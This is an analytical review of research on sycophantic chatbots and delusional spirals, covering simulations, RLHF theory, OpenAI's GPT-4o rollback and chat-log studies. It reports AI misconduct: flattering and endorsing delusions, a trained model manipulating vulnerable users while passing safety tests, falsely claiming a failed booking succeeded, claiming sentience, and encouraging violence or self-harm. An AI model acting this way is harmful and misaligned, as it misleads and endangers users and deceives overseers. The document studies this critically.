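The example also shows how much a single disagreement can lower her belief. She assumes the chatbot disagrees with 20 per cent of true suspicions and 70 per cent of false ones, so a disagreement divides the odds that her suspicion is true by 3.5. If it had disagreed after she reached 50 per cent, her belief would have dropped to about 22 per cent.

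### A model of a rational user

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a fuller model of this mistake and ran it on a computer. Their simulated user wants to settle a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe. She starts undecided, at 50 per cent. Each round of the conversation goes like this:

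1. The user voices one of the two answers. The chance that she voices a given answer equals her current belief in it.
2. The bot privately receives two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the true answer.
3. The bot reports one of them. An impartial bot picks at random and reports truthfully, while a sycophantic bot reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced, whether or not it is true.
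4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the bot is impartial.

The researchers varied sycophancy by changing π, the chance that the bot replies sycophantically in any one round. They tested values from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became at least 99 per cent sure of the false answer. With these settings, each report multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, so she reaches that point once she has heard twelve more reports for the false answer than for the true one.

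Users almost never spiralled into a false belief with an impartial bot, because that took a long run of misleading evidence. Spirals were significantly more common even when only 10 per cent of replies were sycophantic, and the rate kept rising with sycophancy. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users became convinced of the falsehood. The other half became convinced of the truth, but only by luck, because the replies didn't depend on what was true. The sycophantic bot hardened users' early opinions by supporting whatever they voiced in each round, though it had no goal of persuading anyone of either answer.

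False information alone could also mislead the user, so the researchers added a bot that made random claims regardless of her opinion. It also caused spirals, but significantly fewer at every rate above zero. This suggests that the feedback loop between the user's opinion and the bot's replies did harm beyond that of the falsehoods.

### Why true statements and warnings do not end the spiral

Chandra and colleagues tested one obvious remedy, which is to stop the chatbot from making things up. Their sycophantic bot could report only true evidence but could choose which evidence to report. Suppose the user doubts that vaccines are safe, and the day's news contains both a study that correctly finds no link with autism and a true report of a child's severe allergic reaction. The bot reports the allergic reaction and leaves out the study.

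In the model, each piece of evidence has a 40 per cent chance of pointing to the false answer, so an impartial bot reports such evidence 40 per cent of the time. At least one of two pieces points that way 64 per cent of the time, so a truthful sycophant can support a user who has voiced the false answer that often. A sycophant that can invent evidence supports her every time. Limiting the bot to the truth therefore reduced spiralling but did not end it, because the user mistook a biased selection of true evidence for a fair one. Even with 10 per cent sycophancy, the rate of spiralling was significantly higher than with the impartial bot.

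The other remedy they tested was to warn the user. The warned user knows that the bot may be sycophantic and exactly how a sycophantic bot picks its replies, but not how often this bot's replies are sycophantic. After each reply she revises her estimate of the bot's sycophancy along with her belief about vaccines. Warned users spiralled much less often than unwarned users at every level of sycophancy. But when between 10 and 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic, they still spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial bot. At higher levels the rate fell, because the user can tell that the bot nearly always agrees, so she discounts what it reports and stays close to her starting belief. A moderately sycophantic chatbot may therefore be more dangerous to a warned user than a highly sycophantic one.

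The benefits of the two remedies do not simply add together. When the researchers combined them, warned users still did better than unwarned ones, but spirals rose significantly above the baseline once 20 per cent of replies were sycophantic. For warned users, the truthful sycophant was more harmful than the one that invented evidence. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selected truths make the flattery harder for users to detect.

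A real warning would probably achieve less than this, since people can't learn from an on-screen notice exactly how a chatbot picks its replies. Chandra and colleagues note that Brooks eventually suspected his chatbot of sycophancy but continued anyway. So did Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. Chandra and colleagues also cite studies in which some people noticed the flattery and liked it.

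### How far the model applies to people

The simulated user gets information only from the bot, whereas Brooks also had a brother who disagreed with him, experts who did not reply and a second chatbot. She also starts by giving the idea a 50 per cent chance of being true, while most people would give a theory like Brooks's a much lower one. Chandra and colleagues report that a more sceptical starting point reduces the number of spirals but doesn't change the pattern.

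It is also uncertain how often real chatbots are sycophantic in the model's sense. Chandra and colleagues cite research that puts the rate at 50 to 70 per cent, as an order-of-magnitude estimate. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that, in the same research, AI models moved from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7 per cent of cases. In Chandra and colleagues' model, though, even a rate of 10 per cent was enough to make spirals more common.

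Chandra and colleagues present their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a spiral. This is doubtful, because a stubborn person who never takes a chatbot's word for anything would be safer than an ideal reasoner who trusts it. The model does establish the narrower point that a user can end up in a spiral without any lapse in logic. This matters for blame because it means we can't infer from a spiral that the user reasoned badly.

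Batista and Griffiths, both at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion by algebra. In their model, the user forms a guess and the chatbot generates examples as if the guess were true. They prove that these examples leave the average belief across a population of users unchanged, while each individual becomes surer of their own guess. A survey of average opinion could therefore miss the effect. Their proof assumes that people voice each idea about as often as they believe it. But someone with a nagging suspicion may raise it repeatedly while giving it only a 5 per cent chance, as in the worked example. The average belief can then move towards the suspicion too.

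An experiment tested this idea on 557 people, using a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. Many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that increase by two. Over three rounds, GPT-5.1 showed each participant new sequences, and the participant stated a guess and rated their confidence in it. Of the participants who got random sequences of even numbers, 29.5 per cent found the rule, compared with 5.9 per cent of those who used the chatbot with its ordinary behaviour. That was close to the 8.4 per cent for participants whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses, and the ordinary chatbot inflated confidence to a similar degree.

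In another group, the chatbot was told to praise the participant's thinking but not which sequences to show. Of that group, 11.8 per cent found the rule, so praise may do less harm than a poor choice of examples. Participants had no personal stake in the answer and took a median of about five minutes, so the puzzle is a weak guide to how people form beliefs about their own lives.

Naveed and Fain found evidence that the effect is limited. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with versions of GPT-5.4-mini that had different instructions. The version's level of sycophancy did not significantly affect how often people changed their opinions. But people who talked to the version told to put accuracy first were more likely to lose confidence in their view than people who talked to the ordinary one. So the main effect of agreement in a short conversation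 may be to prevent doubts that people would otherwise have had.

### Amplification in both directions

In *Technological folie à deux* (2025), Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues describe a loop they call bidirectional belief amplification, in which the user's beliefs shape the chatbot's replies and the replies strengthen those beliefs. The title refers to a psychiatric phenomenon in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. Dohnány and colleagues make this comparison without claiming that a chatbot has beliefs.

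On their account, the danger arises when human and chatbot tendencies combine. People give more weight to information that fits what they already believe, prefer comforting conclusions, and readily attribute feelings to machines. Chatbots tend to agree, and they adapt their role to the conversation. Together these tendencies can strengthen both the user's original worry and the feeling that the chatbot is a friend who understands. The user may then spend less time with other people, who might have disagreed. If so, the Bayesian model could become more realistic as a spiral goes on, because the user loses the other sources of information that the model leaves out.

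Dohnány and colleagues expect some people to be at greater risk, such as those with psychosis, who tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. In the worked example, a person with this tendency would multiply the odds by more than 2.67 each time the chatbot agreed.

To test the idea, the researchers simulated 300 conversations using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. One copy of the model played a user with a set level of paranoia, who began by saying that their team had not invited them to lunch and asking whether this was deliberate. A second copy played the chatbot in one of six styles, ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Each conversation lasted ten turns, and a third copy rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10.

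The researchers then found that paranoia in a user's message predicted paranoia in the chatbot's next message, and vice versa, after allowing for how paranoid the one replying had already been. The coefficient was 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user, where zero would mean no relationship.

These figures show that each side's paranoia followed the other's, but not that this made paranoia grow. If we read the coefficients as points on the rating scale, a one-point rise in the user's paranoia would raise the chatbot's by 0.45 points, which would in turn raise the user's by about a sixth of a point. An effect that small would fade unless something else sustained it, such as each party's tendency to stay as paranoid as it already was, or the instructions the researchers had given it.

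The bigger limitation is that no human took part. The same model played the user, the chatbot and the judge, and some of the chatbots had instructions to reinforce paranoia. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations provide little evidence about human thinking and that many aspects of their proposal are speculative. The experiment is better evidence about GPT-4o-mini, which reproduced the paranoia in the messages it received. Two of the researchers also report similar dynamics in patients at UK mental health clinics, but these observations do not show what caused the patients' illness.

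### Where the tendency to agree comes from

A model's tendency to agree comes at least partly from training on human approval. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between replies, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score replies. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies more often. If the raters prefer replies that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score those replies highly, so the chatbot learns to agree more.

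*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training makes a model more sycophantic. In an idealised version of the training, the new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief half the time, and agreeing replies score one point more than correcting ones. Training raises the rate of agreement to 73 per cent with β at 1, and to 95 per cent with β at 3. A modest preference among raters can therefore make the model much more likely to agree. If the model had agreed only 1 per cent of the time before training, a β of 1 would raise the rate to just 2.7 per cent, so a model that already corrects the belief almost every time changes less.

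How strongly people prefer agreement, as well as how often, affects whether agreeing replies score higher. Shapira and colleagues show that a few strong rejections of an agreeing reply can outweigh many mild preferences for one.

They also measured how common the problem is. For many questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. They then had a model produce several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic on the questions where agreement scored higher, and more accurate on the rest. Training on approval therefore pushes a model towards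 the truth on most questions but towards flattery on a large minority. Companies' own reward models may favour agreement on a different share of questions.

A rater may prefer a wrong reply because it is supportive and seems kinder, or because the rater shares the mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, because that person is most likely to share the belief behind the question. They have not tested this, but it would apply to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chatbot, where users rate replies to their own messages.

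### A warning from 2024

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already studied what such buttons might do. They trained small models, mainly Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of replies that supported them. The chatbot behaved safely at first but learned within a few rounds of training to encourage them. In another setting, a model learned to tell users that it had booked their tickets when the booking had failed.

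Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character, such as gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. It gave those users harmful encouragement and everyone else proper advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety training improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour. Filtering out bad examples helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

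Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to give approval that a model could exploit. They argued that the results matter as long as a small minority of real people would respond in the same way. The models are now old and were small even then, so the study is best read as an early demonstration that training on user approval could produce this behaviour. Since then, Shapira and colleagues have explained how a bias in people's preferences can grow during training, and an update to ChatGPT has shown what can happen when a company uses approval data from real users.

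### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's 2 May post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

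OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that the memory feature can worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory does so generally. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives a simpler explanation: the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

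OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop it. The automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, though some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable figures over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

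OpenAI wrote this account of its own mistake within days and presented it as an early assessment. Nobody outside the company can tell from it how much each change contributed. But the account is detailed and unflattering to OpenAI, and it fits what Shapira and colleagues later found about approval and agreement. OpenAI describes a general change in the model's behaviour that became clear within days, whereas the simulated model in the 2024 experiment misbehaved only with a few vulnerable users. A company that watched only average ratings could easily miss misbehaviour limited to so few people.

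Naveed and Fain's results help explain why a trial with users can give the wrong answer. Their participants rated the accuracy-first version of GPT-5.4-mini as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, although it was the most accurate under pressure. The versions instructed to be sycophantic scored no better than the ordinary one. If users elsewhere also mark a chatbot down for correcting them, approval ratings will tend to discourage correction even when users don't particularly want praise.

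## What do chat logs show about who influences whom?

In Dohnány and colleagues' simulation, paranoia passed back and forth between two copies of a language model, but no human took part. Logs of real conversations can show whether something similar happens between a person and a chatbot. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) examines this in 390,447 messages from 19 people, taken from the same collection of logs that Moore and colleagues used.

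The researchers wanted to distinguish between two explanations. In the first, the user and the chatbot each make the other's messages more delusional. In the second, the user drives the delusion and the chatbot only echoes it, so the user's thinking would have gone the same way whatever the chatbot replied. A transcript full of agreement is consistent with both. The second explanation also has some clinical support, because contradicting a psychotic patient's delusion is not an effective remedy, so a user might have kept the belief even if the chatbot had argued against it.

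### The people and the labels

The participants came mainly from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them, and from journalists' contacts. Ten mostly used OpenAI's GPT-4o and one mostly used GPT-5. The researchers do not know which model the other eight used. By Moore and colleagues' count, one person supplied 121,415 messages, the smallest log has 125, and the three largest logs make up more than half of the total.

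The delusions also began in different ways, so the same party probably didn't lead in every case. One participant came to believe in a method for seeing into the future after a chatbot explained some physics incorrectly. Another asked for mind-blowing insights into reality, and the chatbot produced a "Stillness Wave Theory" that the user then helped develop. A third gave the chatbot a large amount of text about AI consciousness. A fourth fell in love with a character while writing a screenplay.

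There were too many messages to label by hand, so the researchers used a language model. They instructed it to mark a message as endorsing a delusion if the writer seemed genuinely to believe something impossible or extremely implausible, and to ignore jokes and fiction. It marked 15.3 per cent of the users' messages and 28.6 per cent of the chatbots'. The chatbots' higher rate does not show that they led the users, because a user may state a belief once and then ask ten short questions about it, each of which gets an answer that takes the belief for granted.

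### Four pathways and a formula

To find out who led, Mehta and colleagues estimated how each delusional message changed the chance of later ones along four pathways.

- In belief reinforcement, the chatbot's messages influence the user's later messages.
- In belief mirroring, the user's messages influence the chatbot's later messages.
- In belief entrenchment, the user's messages influence the user's own later messages, since people tend to persist in a belief once they have voiced it.
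- In self-consistency maintenance, the chatbot's messages influence its own later messages.

Their statistical model works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.72. For each message from a user, the model calculates:

log-odds of a delusional message = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here α is the user's baseline, z₁ is what remains of the influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and z₂ is what remains of the influence of the user's own. The two β values measure how strongly each kind of influence acts. A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages. Each z changes from one turn to the next by a simple rule:

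new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + u)

For influence from the other party, u is the number of delusional messages that party has sent since the speaker's last turn. For influence from the speaker's own messages, u is 1 if the speaker's last message was delusional and 0 otherwise. The influence decays at rate λ, with a half-life of ln(2)/λ turns. It therefore builds up when delusional messages come close together and fades between messages that are far apart. All z values reset to zero when a new conversation starts.

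A typical user's message has an estimated 5.4 per cent chance of endorsing a delusion if no delusional messages came before it. The chance rises to about 8.8 per cent if the chatbot has just endorsed one.

### When the chatbot's influence overtakes the user's

Mehta and colleagues estimate the user's influence on the chatbot at 2.57 log-odds, with a half-life of 0.47 turns, and the chatbot's influence on the user at 1.27 log-odds, with a half-life of 0.80 turns. They conclude that users affect chatbots strongly but briefly, while chatbots have a longer-lasting effect on users.

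The formula's timing makes the first half of that conclusion less impressive. The model applies one round of decay before a message has any effect, so neither influence acts at its full starting strength. The table uses the published estimates to trace the influence of a single delusional message over the other party's next three turns.

| Turn of the party being influenced | User's influence on chatbot | Chatbot's influence on user |
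|---|---|---|
| Starting strength, before any decay | 2.57 | 1.27 |
| First | 0.59 (odds × 1.80) | 0.53 (odds × 1.70) |
| Second | 0.13 (odds × 1.14) | 0.22 (odds × 1.25) |
| Third | 0.03 (odds × 1.03) | 0.09 (odds × 1.10) |

The user's influence on the chatbot starts at twice the chatbot's influence on the user, but it fades faster. By the first turn on which it can have an effect, it is only slightly larger. From the second turn onwards, the chatbot's influence is larger, though little of either remains by the third.

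The estimate of 2.57 is also very uncertain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −3.16 to 8.31, which includes zero, although the paper states that the intervals for all four pathways exclude it. The interval for the chatbot's influence on the user is much narrower, from 0.98 to 1.55. Users may still have influenced the chatbots, since experiments with other models show a clear tendency to agree with users. That influence varied a great deal between participants, and 19 people are too few to estimate its average precisely.

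Each party's influence on itself lasts longer, with a half-life of about two and a half turns, so it can build up more. If a chatbot endorses a delusion in every reply, then at the average estimates its influence on its own next reply climbs towards 4.0 log-odds. This raises the chance of another delusional reply from a baseline of 7 per cent to about 81 per cent. The same replies add at most about 0.9 to the user's log-odds of sending a delusional message. With no other influence raising the chance of such a message, it would go from the user's baseline to about 12 per cent.

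### The chatbot's effect on itself and on the user

Mehta and colleagues also calculated the average influence acting at any point in the real conversations. The chatbot's influence on itself was by far the largest, at 1.08 log-odds. At about a quarter of all messages, it multiplied the odds of a delusional reply by at least 7.4. The user's influence on the chatbot averaged only 0.25 log-odds. The researchers compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after someone sets it in motion.

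The figure of 1.08 describes influence on what the chatbots wrote next, so it doesn't show that the chatbots did most of the harm. A delusional reply harms the user only if it affects what the user thinks or does. The chatbots' influence on the users' messages averaged 0.38, and the users' influence on their own messages averaged 0.39. The confidence intervals overlap so much that the two are indistinguishable. If we accept the model, the chatbots' earlier messages and the users' own contributed about equally to what the users went on to write.

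That balance depends on how much each party wrote. Summed over all later turns, one delusional message from a user raises the log-odds of delusion in that user's later messages by about 3.0, and one from a chatbot raises them by about 0.9. A person's own statement seems to have had a more lasting effect than any single reply. The chatbots sent more than twice as many delusional messages, which probably explains much of why their total influence was about equal to the users'.

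The chatbot's influence on itself still matters to the developer, because it sustained the replies that could influence the user. A model may keep writing about a delusion because the delusion is already in its own earlier text, even when the user has stopped asking for support. Much of the discussion of delusional spirals blames sycophancy, but a developer who removed all flattery might not remove this tendency.

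Some of the chatbot's apparent influence on its own later replies may come from the user. When a user who believes in a new physics writes "go on" or asks for the next chapter, the labelling model may not label the request as delusional. The chatbot's next reply then appears to follow only from its previous one, although the user asked for it.

### Prediction and causation

These estimates are based on the assumption that the chatbots had some effect on the users. To test this, Mehta and colleagues fitted a second model without the pathway from chatbot to user. The full model made the observed labels more probable. The likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures the improvement, was 3,007.66 with three degrees of freedom. An improvement this large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand.

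With so many messages, however, even a tiny improvement will pass such a test. Spread over the 180,921 user messages, the improvement amounts to a relative increase of only about 0.8 per cent in the probability that the full model gave the correct label on a typical message. The comparison is good evidence that the chatbots' messages helped to predict what users wrote next, but not that they made a large difference.

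Prediction also does not establish causation. In 1969 the economist Clive Granger proposed a test now called Granger causality. One series of events Granger-causes another if adding its past to the other's own past improves forecasts of the other. Falling barometer readings pass this test for storms, but they do not cause storms. Mehta and colleagues say they mean influence only in this statistical sense and that an unobserved factor could explain the result. The best test of causation would be to recreate a delusion in a controlled experiment, which they rule out as highly unethical.

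One possible hidden cause is an illness that worsens during the conversation. A user might have stopped sleeping and be becoming manic. She hints at a special mission in a message that the labelling model marks as ordinary. The chatbot states the mission explicitly, and she declares it openly in her next message. The chatbot's message predicted hers, but the mania may have caused both. The chatbot's wording could equally have turned a vague feeling into a belief, and the transcript would look the same in either case.

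Errors in the labels can make this problem worse. In a check of only 20 messages for each label, human raters agreed with the labelling model on 9 of the 12 chatbot messages and 8 of the 12 user messages it had marked as delusional. The raters agreed with each other only moderately, with kappa scores of 0.60 for chatbot messages and 0.53 for user messages, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the labels miss a belief that a user has already expressed, the statistical model may attribute its later appearance to the chatbot instead of to the user's earlier messages. The labelling model was also given the three preceding messages, so a delusional reply could have made the user's answer look more delusional than it was. It was instructed to use those messages only to clarify meaning, which may have limited the problem. Random errors can instead hide a real influence.

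The sample is also biased. Most participants came forward because they felt harmed, and Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. Someone who read a chatbot's flattery and dismissed it would not appear in the data. The study therefore cannot show how common such spirals are, and the average influence among ordinary users could be much smaller.

The model also scores every message that does not endorse a delusion as zero, whether the message says "there is no evidence for this" or is about something unrelated. Refusals and corrections therefore have no effect of their own, and the model can't be used to estimate whether a chatbot that disagreed would have weakened the belief. It also leaves out the user's family, friends and sleep, and it resets all influence to zero with each new chat, even though a belief can persist between chats.

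Interviews can fill in some of what the logs omit. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed nine people who said they had been through one. According to Moore and colleagues, many of them also supplied logs, and their accounts match the logs. This makes it less likely that the researchers misread role-play as belief. But people who have come out of a delusion may not know what drew them into it, and a support group can lead its members to tell their stories in similar ways.

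### What the messages contained

Moore and colleagues devised 28 labels for what users and chatbots wrote, several of which apply to both. The table gives the share of messages that received a label, calculated for each participant and then averaged so that the longest logs do not dominate.

| Theme | Chatbot messages | User messages |
|---|---|---|
| Awakening, emergence or other metaphysical ideas | 41.7% | 19.3% |
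| Endorsement of a delusion | 29.4% | 15.5% |
| Claim or belief that the chatbot is sentient | 21.2% | 20.6% |
| Friendship or partnership | 10.8% | 21.6% |
| Romantic interest | 9.1% | 5.8% |

The chatbots expressed metaphysical and delusional ideas more often than the users did, while the users more often expressed friendship. All 19 participants wrote at least five messages that treated the chatbot as sentient, and in 18 of the 19 logs the chatbot claimed or implied sentience at least as often.

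The most frequent label was positive affirmation, which applied to 65 per cent of chatbot messages. Moore and colleagues report some form of sycophancy in more than 70 per cent, although their introduction says more than 80. Both figures are on the high side because they include replies that only summarise what the user had written, and summarising can be a way to check understanding as well as a form of flattery.

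Some labels are much more reliable than others. Human raters agreed closely with the labelling model on romantic interest and claims of sentience, but agreement on friendly messages from chatbots was hardly better than chance. Raters accepted only 4 of the 13 messages that the model had marked as ascribing grand significance to the user, so the 37.5 per cent figure for such messages is probably too high.

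The same weakness affects the label for dismissing evidence against a belief, which would be especially useful for judging whether a chatbot kept a pattern going. Moore and colleagues found that chatbots did this in 2.7 per cent of their messages. One participant, for instance, presented articles and accounts from acquaintances that cast doubt on AI sentience, and the chatbot explained them away. But the sample that people checked contained no clear example of this, so nobody knows how accurate the figure is. The figure is also a share of all the chatbots' messages, so it doesn't show how often they explained doubt away when a user raised it.

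The labels also show which messages tended to follow others. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do so within the next three messages as it was on average across all the logs, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. This looks like mirroring, with a false claim about sentience added. But romantic messages cluster in romantic conversations, so part of the increase would appear even if no message had prompted the next.

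Conversations also continued more than twice as long, on average, after a message of romantic interest from either the user or the chatbot. For each label, Moore and colleagues compared how many messages remained after a message with the label and after one without it, at the same relative point in a conversation. By the same measure, conversations continued longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient or to have abilities it lacked, and after remarks about the user's grand significance.

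One explanation is that such messages keep people talking. In Stanford Report's *When AI relationships trigger ‘delusional spirals’* (2026), Moore suggests this happens because systems tend to extend conversations and defer to the user. But a long conversation gives romance more time to develop, and some people may both write more and fall in love more readily. The comparison does not adjust for differences between participants. Moore and colleagues accept early in their paper that these themes could either promote heavy use or result from it, but their conclusion that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations" is stronger than this evidence supports.

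The researchers confirmed by hand 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm and 82 in which they expressed thoughts of violence. After the first group, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent. After the violent messages, it discouraged violence in 16.7 per cent of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3 per cent, though another passage of the paper gives 17 per cent. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company for supposedly killing his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and, if he still wanted to "burn them", do it with her beside him.

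That reply is shocking whatever the overall rate was. The percentages are less certain, because the researchers did not check all the chatbots' replies by hand. In their test sample, raters confirmed only three of the ten messages marked as facilitating violence and three of the ten marked as facilitating self-harm. Only two participants wrote five or more violent messages, so the rate may mostly reflect a couple of logs.

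### The view that technology only supplies the content

Some psychologists doubt this is new. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, point out that people with psychosis have long built books, films, music and new technologies into their delusions. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them, in some cases through invisible wires. Later patients believed that people on television or radio were talking about them, but few people conclude that broadcasting made them ill. On this view, culture supplies the subject matter of a delusion but doesn't cause the illness.

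The logs fit this view in some respects. About half of them feature AI sentience, as one would expect if people in 2025 drew their delusions from the technology they were using. Delusions have drawn on other technologies too. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, a review of the psychiatric literature, links recommendation feeds to beliefs about surveillance, because the suggestions can match a person so closely that they feel like monitoring.

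Many participants may also have been vulnerable before they began. In 15 of the 19 logs, the labelling model found at least five messages in which users said they had, or believed they had, a mental disorder. This count includes self-diagnoses and conditions such as ADHD that are very different from psychosis. Without medical records, we cannot tell how many participants would have become delusional anyway.

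Still, a technology can both supply the content of a delusion and strengthen it. A chatbot can tell a user that his delusion is true, whereas a television presenter cannot hear a viewer who thinks the news is about him. *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry* accepts that delusions incorporate the technology of their time, but treats continuous dialogue as a different kind of influence because it can mirror feelings and provide a story that confirms the delusion. Carlbring and Andersson argue that the risk has precedents, but they also accept that sycophancy may reinforce psychotic thinking, so they are not claiming that chatbots make no difference.

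However, the fact that chatbots differ from other media does not prove that their effects differ. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions*, list constant availability, emotional mirroring and feedback that responds to the user as features that set chatbots apart. They present these as ideas for research and make no causal claim.

Sorting the reported cases by the chatbot's role makes the disagreement more precise. A researcher who has done this, interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), says a chatbot may be a catalyst that triggers psychosis in someone with no history of it, an amplifier that worsens existing symptoms, or a co-author that helps develop a dangerous story. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes the remaining role, in which AI is only the object of the delusion.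 Anyone who thinks technology only supplies content must place every case in this last group.

In several of the chat logs, a chatbot visibly added to the user's delusion, which makes it hard to accept that the chatbot was only passive. The logs are much weaker evidence that a chatbot was ever a catalyst for a delusion, which the researcher in the Harvard Gazette interview calls "very hard to prove".

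A chatbot could do serious harm without being a catalyst. Mehta and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which 11 per cent of healthy adults scored higher for delusional ideas than the average patient in hospital with psychotic symptoms. According to that study, the patients differed in how much the ideas preoccupied them, how firmly they believed them and how much distress they felt. If so, someone could live for years with an odd belief about physics and come to harm only when it takes up most of their time. Thousands of messages about the belief are a sign of preoccupation, and a chatbot that always replies makes it easier to keep going. The logs cannot show whether the same people would have found another outlet.

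## Does changing the chatbot's behaviour change the outcome?

Researchers cannot tell from chat logs like those that Mehta and colleagues analysed whether a chatbot made a difference, because the user and the chatbot change together. In a controlled comparison, they avoid this problem by changing only the chatbot's behaviour and seeing whether the outcome changes. When people take part, researchers randomly assign them to different chatbots. This spreads any participants who are sleeping badly or becoming ill roughly evenly across the groups, so a large difference between the groups probably comes from the chatbots.

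The most direct experiment would give half of a group of volunteers a chatbot that encourages delusions and count how many became deluded, but running it would be unethical. Allan Brooks came out of his delusion with suicidal thoughts, and other cases have ended in death. Volunteers could not give informed consent without learning that the chatbot would mislead them, which would spoil the test. Researchers who deceive participants normally tell them the truth afterwards, but a person with a firm delusion might not believe it.

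Researchers have therefore studied parts of the question separately. Some compare how different chatbots respond to the same user, with no real person at risk. Others let people talk to different chatbots but measure milder outcomes, such as loneliness or willingness to apologise.

### One simulated user, four versions of ChatGPT

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had the language model Kimi K2 play a user with conspiratorial, manic or pseudo-scientific ideas. It held 14 conversations of 20 turns with each of four versions of ChatGPT, for a total of 56. The versions were GPT-4o and GPT-5, each tested in the ChatGPT app and through the API, which lets other software send messages to a model directly. Most researchers test through the API because they can automate it, but most people use the app.

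Research assistants pasted the app's messages back and forth. Two of them graded each reply for four good behaviours, such as pushing back or referring the user to help, and four bad ones, such as sycophancy or treating a delusion as true. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

In the app, GPT-4o scored three times as high as GPT-5 for bad behaviour. In one conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials, and then a fake company denial. GPT-5 scored only slightly higher for good behaviour. Both models referred the user to help about equally often, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked around the fourth turn, while GPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on. GPT-5's pattern is probably safer, since a user who is still in difficulty after 20 turns needs help more than one who has just started.

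GPT-5 still scored nearly 1 per turn for sycophancy, which Kirgis and colleagues describe as almost one sycophantic behaviour in every turn. But the score also reflects how strong each behaviour is, so it could also mean a severe instance in every third reply.

The results also depended on whether the researchers used the app or the API. GPT-4o scored nearly twice as high for bad behaviour through the API as in the app, and it referred the user to help 40 times as often in the app. For GPT-5, the difference was smaller and went the other way. OpenAI presents the API versions as matching the app, so something besides the model's name must have affected the replies, perhaps the app's standing instructions or filters.

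Behaviour also changed over time. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored about ten times as high for bad behaviour as for good through the API. In October, under the same model name, it scored higher for good behaviour than for bad by a similar factor. The August figures came from an earlier run of the benchmark that Kirgis and colleagues adapted. GPT-4o scored about the same in both runs, so an unannounced change to GPT-5 is a more likely explanation than a difference in procedure.

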